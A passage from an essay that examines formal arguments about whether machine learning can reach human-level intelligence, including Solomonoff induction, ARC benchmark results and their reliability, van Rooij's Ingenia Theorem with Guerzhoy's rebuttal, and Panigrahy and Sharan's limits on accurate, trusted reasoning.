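A network that is almost ideal on average can still predict particular patterns very badly. Li and Teng (2026) calculate how badly in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a pattern makes up one billionth of the training mixture, and a network's average penalty over a whole sequence is 0.001 bits above the lowest possible. The network could then guess blindly on a million symbols of that pattern, because each blind guess adds at most one bit to the penalty, and a million bits multiplied by one billionth is 0.001. An ideal learner would make at most about 30 mistakes on the same pattern.

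The extra error on a pattern can be as large as the average shortfall divided by the pattern's weight. But the extra error averaged over all patterns, in proportion to their weights, is only about as large as the shortfall. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on broad tests but fail badly at something unusual. It also suggests adding training data for rare patterns that matter.

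The theorem guarantees a finite total error on every pattern in the mixture. By Putnam's argument, no program can achieve this if the mixture contains every computable pattern. So no real network can be close to Solomonoff's rule in Li and Teng's sense over unlimited sequences, although it can be close to the best predictor for a more limited mixture.

Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff's rule in any interesting sense. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to learn new tasks from examples in its prompt could be a sign that it roughly approximates the rule, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the claim in its title. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that any decent predictor exploits the obvious regularities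 in its data, so successful prediction is compatible with the rule but isn't evidence of it. Sterkenburg also doubts that the rule can explain why deep networks do well on new data. He thinks that a network's preference for simple hypotheses is only the start of an explanation, because someone still has to show why that particular preference suits the data.

The sceptics seem right about the evidence. A network that matched the best tree predictor would predict many sequences well but never fully learn the primes. But this dispute matters for AI only if premise 2 is true, because if people don't carry out ideal induction, a network doesn't have to do so to match them.

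### The case in "From AGI to ASI"

Genewein and colleagues use the theory of ideal induction to argue for optimism about machines. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AIXI combines an ideal predictor with a planner, and recent work suggests that the predictor could in principle do most of the job.
2. Training a network to predict could in principle approach the ideal predictor.
3. Developers already train enormous networks to predict text from the internet, which contains traces of a vast range of tasks. This is a "resource-bounded approximation" of universal compression, and it gets better with scale.
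4. Developers can then add planning, for example by letting the model search through possible actions or by training it on rewards.

They conclude that the theory gives some support to the idea that present methods could achieve a great deal. But they call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that fundamental shortcomings might still become apparent. They note that today's models have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and acknowledge that most practical progress in AI has not come from this theory.

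Their caution is appropriate. Step 2 describes what would happen with a large enough network, enough data and a training method that always finds the best weights. It says nothing about how much of each is enough to reach the human level. Genewein and colleagues themselves point out that blind search fails in almost every realistic problem, even with more computing power, and that breakthroughs usually come from better biases and shortcuts. (MPL's advantage over Fleet is a small example.)

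The theory shows that the uncomputability of ideal induction doesn't prevent computers from getting steadily closer to useful parts of it, which makes premise 2 harder to defend. It doesn't show that scaling will succeed.

### The argument from inductive bias

Some critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same theory. The blog post *Solomonoff Prior and the Inductive Limits of Deep Learning* argues that language models can't achieve general intelligence because they depend on inductive bias. It illustrates this with ARC, a test the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

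An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, often three, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people can solve most of the tasks. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

The post's argument has four main steps:

1. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so every practical learner needs an inductive bias.
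2. A deep network's bias is to compress, keeping the features that helped in training and discarding the rest.
3. Two ARC tasks may need completely different features. For a grid containing a red rectangle, one task may ask for the number of objects, another for the rectangle's colour, and a third for its distance from the edge. "One object" is a perfect summary for the first task and useless for the others.
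4. By the "no free lunch" theorem, a learner that gains on some problems must lose on others. So no single network can do well on every task.

The post defines general intelligence as the ability to solve every solvable problem. Its conclusion is true under that definition, but people don't have general intelligence either. They too rely on inductive bias, as the post's statement that both brains and artificial networks compress information implies. Even ideal induction has a bias, which comes from the choice of universal machine.

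The no free lunch theorem assumes that all possible problems are equally likely, and in that case nobody can learn anything. Suppose a learner has seen 0101 and has to predict the next bit. The resulting string will be either 01010 or 01011. If both are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, whether it comes from a network, a person or Solomonoff's rule. The theorem therefore can't show that people have an ability networks lack.

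Step 3 describes a real difficulty, but a network doesn't have to reduce a grid to a single summary before it has information about the task. A language model receives the original grid together with the examples, and its predictions can depend on both. The post says that people choose what to ignore by comparing the examples. The argument doesn't show that a program can't do the same, and MPL does it with lists.

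Experiments have to settle whether trained networks do it well. The post cites models from 2024 that retrained themselves on one ARC task at a time and couldn't transfer what they learned to the next. It also proposes testing whether a model's inner layers merge concepts such as "square" and "rectangle" too early, but gives no results.

### What happened on ARC

When the post appeared, no machine had reached human performance on ARC. Since then, a model has reportedly passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. Human test-takers averaged 60%. OpenAI's o3 reportedly scored 3.0% in May 2025, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 92.5% in July 2026.

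ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The lower score came from a standard harness that is the same for every company's model, and the higher one came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

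The lower figure is fairer for comparing models, but the higher figure counts just as much for premise 2, because a model and its harness together are still a computer program.

These results refute the suggestion that networks must fail at ARC's puzzles, though the theorem that every computable learner fails on some problems still holds. Other researchers have used the theory of ideal induction to help solve the puzzles rather than as a reason to expect failure. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression of the data.

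### Are the scores trustworthy?

Landgrebe and Smith, who think that nobody can model a system as complex as the brain, also reject high test scores as evidence of general intelligence. They raise three main objections but don't discuss ARC, so it is worth checking which objections apply there.

The first is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a study in which researchers blanked out wrong options in multiple-choice questions and commercial models could guess what they were. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

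This applies much less to ARC. ARC Prize keeps the tasks it uses for official scores private, so a model can't learn them from the internet. But to test a commercial model, it has to send the tasks to the company's servers, and some could leak that way.

The second complaint is that the tests are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked, which understates a capable model's ability. Such errors can't be common in ARC-AGI-2 if a model gave the expected answer to 92.5% of the tasks. Landgrebe and Smith also object that models used as judges tend to give higher scores to long answers with impressive-looking citations. ARC avoids this problem because each answer is a grid that is checked for an exact match with the correct one.

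Their third complaint is that developers optimise for the score. They cite the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

ARC is vulnerable to this because it is famous and developers can see from the public tasks what the hidden ones look like. They can then generate many similar puzzles for training. Some of the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% may reflect practice with coloured grids. But even a practised solver has to infer the rule of each new puzzle, and people also get better at puzzles with practice. The change to interactive games also made practice on the old format less useful, at least for a while.

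Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail tests whose content is absent from their training material, if testers keep renewing the tests and nobody can optimise for them. ARC's hidden tasks partly meet these conditions, and the results so far count against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that a grid puzzle is a small, closed world and that their prediction is about open environments that keep changing, which ARC doesn't test. They also concede that flawed tests are no evidence that general intelligence is impossible for machines.

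Even an honest score of 100% on ARC would not show that a model carries out ideal induction. The test has finitely many tasks, and an ordinary program could solve all of them while failing on infinitely many other computable patterns. A perfect score would not show human-level general intelligence either. An electrician has to remember last week's job, notice that a customer has misunderstood the quote, and find a fault in a house unlike any they have worked in, and ARC tests very little of this. Li and Teng's theorem is a further reason for caution, because a model with a high average score can still perform very badly in rare situations, some of which matter a great deal.

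## 2024–2026: Proofs that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence

Since 2024, several researchers have claimed to prove that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence, and high test scores can't refute a proof. The most ambitious of these purported proofs no longer relies on the idea that people do something uncomputable. It assumes that a program with human abilities exists and might even run quickly. Its purported conclusion is that nobody could find this program by machine learning, because the search would take far too long.

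This version of the weakened premise 2 survives most of the objections so far. The physical Church–Turing thesis implies only that a suitable program exists. Similarly, the universal approximation theorems, which Landgrebe and Smith list among the arguments against their own view, show that a large enough neural network with the right weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they appeal to, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. He finds that a surprising number amount to the claim that models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data.

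### Dr. Ingenia's problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from human behaviour. They make the job as easy as they can. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer can use any learning method, present or future. They also assume that human cognition is computable, so at least one suitable program exists.

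They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning, and its formal version goes roughly like this:

- A situation is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. In each situation, certain behaviours count as human-like.
- The engineer can draw as many examples of situations and behaviours as time allows from a distribution D.
- The engineer has to find a program of at most *K* bits that, in new situations from D, picks a human-like behaviour more often than blind guessing would.

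The required margin over guessing can be tiny. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided that its chance of success shrinks no faster than that either. If situations take 100 bits, half of all behaviours are human-like, and *d* is 1, it would be enough for one attempt in 100 to produce a program that is right 51% of the time.

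Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, and they call the result the Ingenia Theorem.

### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that an efficient method for one problem would also solve another problem that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Someone can draw examples that each consist of *n* bits and a yes-or-no label, and knows that one of two cases holds:

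1. Some efficient program of at most *k* bits labels every example correctly.
2. No program of at most *k* bits, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The problem is to tell which case holds. This can be hard, even though the cases are very different, because in the first case the labels can look random to anyone who hasn't found the program.

Now suppose that someone had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

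1. Give the method the examples, setting *K* equal to *k*, and let it produce a program.
2. Test that program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

With the numbers above, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed, because the probability that all fail is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Testing each program on a million fresh examples would easily distinguish a score of 51% from 50%. In case 2, no program short enough can beat a coin toss except by luck in the test. So an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would give an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

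Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku puzzles of any size. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would lead to efficient methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, even one that uses random numbers and occasionally makes a mistake, but nobody has proved it. The Ingenia Theorem reasonably depends on these assumptions, which Guerzhoy writes as P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP.

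### Why approximation is not supposed to help

People who reject premise 2 usually say that an approximation is good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that their theorem covers approximations, since it requires the engineer to do only slightly better than chance. They also reject the idea of modelling one ability at a time. If engineers could efficiently model each ability and efficiently combine the models, they would have an efficient method for the whole problem, which the theorem rules out.

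They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual use but will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", and that careful tests will reveal these errors.

Being wrong in exponentially many situations isn't necessarily a serious fault. There are about 10^301 situations of 1,000 bits, so a program that was wrong in only one in a million would still be wrong in about 10^295 of them. The important measure is how often a program is wrong in the situations that come up. On that measure, van Rooij and colleagues make the much stronger claim that existing systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard.

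That is hard to reconcile with what language models do. A model chooses each word or word fragment from a list of tens of thousands, and its choice matches what a human writer wrote far more often than blind guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about all human behaviour, not just text, and about what happens as situations get longer and longer. But a system with human-level abilities only has to cope with situations as complicated as those people cope with, and the theorem gives no length at which the problem becomes infeasible.

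### What the theorem is about

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem.

Guerzhoy argues that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, Perfect-vs-Chance supplies D, which can be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those other distributions, and then step 1 of the reduction wouldn't work. The proof works only if the method has to succeed whatever D is, and the appendix to the paper does require this.

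So the theorem shows that no efficient method can learn from every efficiently sampleable distribution, assuming that NP-hard problems are as hard as they seem. Guerzhoy notes that this was already well known, and cites Valiant's 1984 paper on learning from examples. It doesn't follow from every learner failing on something that every learner fails on the things people do. The original argument about ideal induction has the same gap.

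To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so he can replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for the photograph" throughout. The proof would then show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks learned to do this in 2012. To rule out the objection that they succeeded by a fluke, he adds that a similar substitution would "prove" that nobody can learn to separate images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones.

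In a preprint of a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict how people perform on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. This does not answer the ImageNet example, because nothing in the proof distinguishes narrow tasks, such as labelling photographs, from general ones. The brightness task can also involve images with any number of pixels, and it stays easy as the images grow.

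### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a mistake about SAT, the problem of finding a way to satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but that doesn't make every list of conditions difficult. Suppose that a host is choosing guests for a party and has four conditions:

- Ann comes or Ben comes.
- Ben stays away or Cat comes.
- Cat stays away or Dan stays away.
- Ann comes or Dan comes.

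If Ann is left out, Ben must come by the first condition, so Cat must come by the second, and Dan must stay away by the third. But this breaks the fourth condition, so Ann has to come. The host can settle the other guests in the same way, and inviting Ann, Ben and Cat works.

This was easy because each condition has only two parts, so ruling out one part forces the other. Problems of this kind are called 2-SAT. With 1,000 guests, the host would have to test at most 2,000 assumptions, although there are 2^1,000 possible guest lists. If a condition has three parts, such as "Ann, Ben or Cat comes", leaving Ann out doesn't determine what Ben does. The host may have to guess, and each guess can lead to further guesses. In the worst case, every known method for such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the number of guests.

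Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that a large class of learning problems contains hard cases, but not that learning human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that it is an easy case.

An older argument has a similar gap. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human-level cognition requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out which of a vast number of beliefs a new event affects. The problem is intractable in general. But as Guerzhoy observes, Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly.

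The gap between the worst case and ordinary practice has widened in recent years. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computation blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people expected from a proof that P = NP, while cryptographic codes, which are deliberately designed to be hard to break, remain unbroken.

### The reply so far

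One defence is that D isn't completely arbitrary, because the theorem covers only distributions that a program can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this important. If human cognition is itself an efficient computation, human behaviour belongs to this class. But the class also includes gibberish that no person would ever produce, and the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs in a way nobody knows how to reverse. Human behaviour could therefore belong to the class without being one of its hard cases.

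The finished article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2026 and still relies on the theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. In it, van Rooij and Guest write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" by machine learning. They softened one sentence from the preprint, which said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way. The article says that AI systems "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable way that extends across domains. The weaker wording is closer to what a result about efficiency could support, but it still needs a proof about human behaviour in particular.

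### Would the theorem rule out people?

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human thinking is efficient, so the theorem doesn't directly rule out human intelligence. But children also learn from examples, and they come to behave roughly as other people do after seeing only a small and messy sample of human behaviour. That would be hard to explain if learning human behaviour from examples were intractable for every method, even with perfect data.

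Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has prepared children for what they need to learn. It surely has, but that preparation is an inductive bias, and the theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including methods with the same bias as a child. So either the theorem is wrong about human behaviour, or finding that bias has to count as part of the intractable search.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper applies the second possibility to evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such a coincidence. His own rebuttal suggests a less dramatic explanation, that the problem evolution solved may not have been one of the hard ones. Evolution produced one kind of intelligent animal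 and didn't have to solve every problem in an NP-hard class.

A defender can fairly reply that evolution had billions of years and never had to match a target chosen in advance. The first point is a reason to think that finding human-level intelligence could take a great deal of time and computation. The second also applies to AI developers, who can, for instance, train a program by rewarding correct answers without making it behave like anyone in particular.

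The theorem's definition of success is a problem because AI-by-Learning measures how closely a program resembles people, while human-level general intelligence requires a program to do about as well as people. Under AI-by-Learning, a program that reproduced common human mistakes on a mathematics exam would do better than one that solved every problem by methods no person would use.

### What a repaired proof would need

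Guerzhoy thinks someone could try to repair the proof, but he sees large obstacles. The first is that a theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour. Real situations and behaviours are highly structured. For example, photographs have edges and objects, and chess players make legal moves. A proof would have to show that the learning problem stays hard despite this structure.

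Guerzhoy doubts that finding a hard problem within human behaviour would help such a proof much. People with pen and paper can carry out a vast range of algorithms, including encryption, so the data might contain examples that no efficient learner could predict. But if the data include people's working, the task may become much easier, and if someone removes the working on purpose, the task may become hard but uninteresting. For example, without the key, neither machines nor people can learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key used only once), so a machine doesn't need this ability to reach the human level.

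Inductive bias is a further obstacle to proving that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, suit photographs partly because they treat a pattern much the same way wherever it appears in the image. An impossibility proof would have to cover every bias that engineers might discover, including any that suits human behaviour as well as the convolutional design suits photographs.

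The reduction also depends on the limit on program length. In case 2 of Perfect-vs-Chance, programs of up to *k* bits are no better than a coin toss, but a longer program might do well. If the learning method could return such a program, the procedure might answer "case 1" when case 2 was true, and the reduction would fail. Developers don't insist on the shortest program that works, so a theorem about them would have to allow for some extra length.

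None of this shows that machine learning will reach the human level. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. He also expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone can prove that such a system is possible.

### Schlereth's argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Other recent proofs again rely on uncomputability. ICBTheory describes three barriers to AGI in an argument that is part of Max Schlereth's theory of the Infinite Choice Barrier. The first barrier comes from the uncomputability results of Gödel and Turing, the second from information theory, and the third from Kolmogorov complexity. The third is the basis for his claim that no finite algorithm, however large, can learn to solve many social problems.

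The argument assumes that an algorithm can generalise from data only by compressing them. This is partly true, because even Solomonoff's rule can learn nothing from a sequence that has no short program. Incompressible strings are also common. Among all strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few programs that short.

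But that count gives every string equal weight, as coin tosses would, whereas social life has patterns, such as people saying "good morning" in the morning and lowering their voices at funerals. Showing that what remains beyond these patterns is incompressible would take evidence. That evidence can't be a proof about particular records of social life, because Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain fixed limit. Someone who knows that a string came from coin tosses can be nearly certain that it is incompressible, but nobody has comparable knowledge about jokes or apologies.

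Another problem with the argument is that data can be partly incompressible and still easy to learn from. Suppose 1,000 people hear the same remark, and each independently has a 90% chance of taking it as a joke. A record of their reactions takes about 469 bits on average, and no program can shorten it much further. Yet a learner that always predicts "joke" will be right about 90% of the time. The incompressible part is the list of exceptions, which people can't predict either.

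Schlereth exempts people from his argument because he thinks they aren't purely algorithmic. When a reader on Hacker News asked how he distinguished people from machines, Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, answered that artificial systems have no feelings and no "I", and that the reader's subtle irony suggested a mind that was more than an algorithm. But language models also produce ironic sentences about themselves, and whether a system has feelings doesn't settle which problems it can solve. So the argument exempts human intelligence only by assuming that people do something no program can do.

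Schlereth's definition of general intelligence also varies. *The infinite choice barrier* defines AGI as an algorithmic system with universal cognitive competence. According to mita, in *AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, his first paper defines it as something that acts flexibly and competently in a wide range of human-like situations. People can do that without having universal competence, so a proof about universal competence doesn't apply to the ability that people have.

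### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, have a theorem with a valid proof and clearly stated assumptions. It is about AI systems that can either answer a question or say "don't know". They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. If it uses random numbers, every answer it has any chance of giving must be true.
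- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem, and in its simplest version it goes like this:

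1. Let A be an accurate system that always finishes. As in Turing's proof, write a program G that asks A about G itself. G runs forever if A answers that G always stops, and otherwise stops at once.
2. Since A is accurate, it never answers that G always stops.
3. So G always stops.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G stops. A itself can never say so.

A longer version covers systems that use random numbers or sometimes run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. They also weaken the accuracy requirement, so that the probabilities a system gives only have to be within 25 percentage points of the correct ones. Even then, every such system that always finishes must output "don't know" for some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

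Another version accounts for time limits, which makes it more relevant to real computers. Suppose a program runs A on the question of whether the program itself will still be running after a trillion steps. If A outputs "yes", the program stops at once, and otherwise it runs forever. An accurate system can't output "yes" early, because the program would then stop and the answer would be false. It has to output "don't know" or wait until nearly a trillion steps have passed. A person who trusts A can conclude in a few lines that the program will still be running after a trillion steps.

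This is a better argument than Lucas's, which required people to know that their own reasoning was consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan make the corresponding assumption explicit by calling it trust, and they say they aren't trying to prove a general difference between people and machines. If the trust is mistaken, the person's conclusion about G may be false.

The theorem doesn't separate people from computers. A second program that assumed A was accurate could follow the same steps and answer correctly about G. That program would have a blind spot of its own, but so would a person. If Maria's brain is computable, someone could write a version of G that simulates her instead of running A. If she never gave a false answer, she could never say that this program stops, although friends who trusted her could.

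People also fail the definition of human-level reasoning for two simpler reasons. Like Leike's definition read strictly, it requires the ability to do everything that humans can do collectively, including the specialised work of every living mathematician. It also requires a level of accuracy that no person has, since everyone sometimes gives a wrong answer. The theorem allows for a machine about as capable and fallible as a person, and such a machine would have human-level general intelligence.

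The theorem matters more for safety, because a system that never makes a false claim, and that people rightly trust, must stay silent about some things that those people can work out for themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that developers could train a new version of A to answer the question about G, but the new version would face a new G. They add that a system with such gaps could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) studies a related tension between safety and generality in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He examines whether anyone can verify that an AGI has the goals its makers intended, not whether anyone can build one.

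### What could a universal problem solver be?

Several of these proofs set a standard of generality that people don't meet. *The Relativity of AGI* explains why this keeps happening. A "universal problem solver" that must solve every problem must solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If someone restricts the problems to ones an algorithm can solve, "universal" just means competent within the chosen limits. Schlereth's "universal cognitive competence" is an example of the first, impossible standard.

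The paper is equally critical of the phrase "human-level", arguing that people differ too much in their abilities, education and tools to provide a fixed standard for comparison. It adds that people aren't general in any formal sense. They are bad at large sums, which are easy for a machine, and good at understanding hints in conversation, because they grew up hearing them.

These are fair reasons not to treat "human-level" as a mathematical term, but they are a bigger problem for someone trying to prove that machines can't reach human level than for someone who doubts that claim. A vague standard can still have clear cases. People can agree that a machine drives about as well as a human driver without agreeing on which driver, and a system that could do almost any office job after ordinary training would be close to human-level on most reasonable definitions. But an impossibility proof needs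 one exact definition, and someone must then show that people satisfy it.

The paper also shows that a system might count as an AGI for one mixture of tasks but not for a very slightly different one. If the standard is success on 95% of tasks and a system scores exactly 95%, it would fail if a tenth of a percent of the tasks changed from ones it can do to ones it can't. A system that scored 99% would still pass after such a change, though slight changes to every task at once could lower its score further. People's abilities are fragile in this way too, as when a fluent reader slows down badly because the page is upside down.

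Finally, the paper argues that no program can correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else. The reason is similar to why no program can solve the halting problem, and it applies equally to an AI that tries to certify itself. This limit covers certifying all possible systems, so it doesn't prevent anyone from building an AGI or from gathering good evidence about a particular one, for example by observing how it performs.
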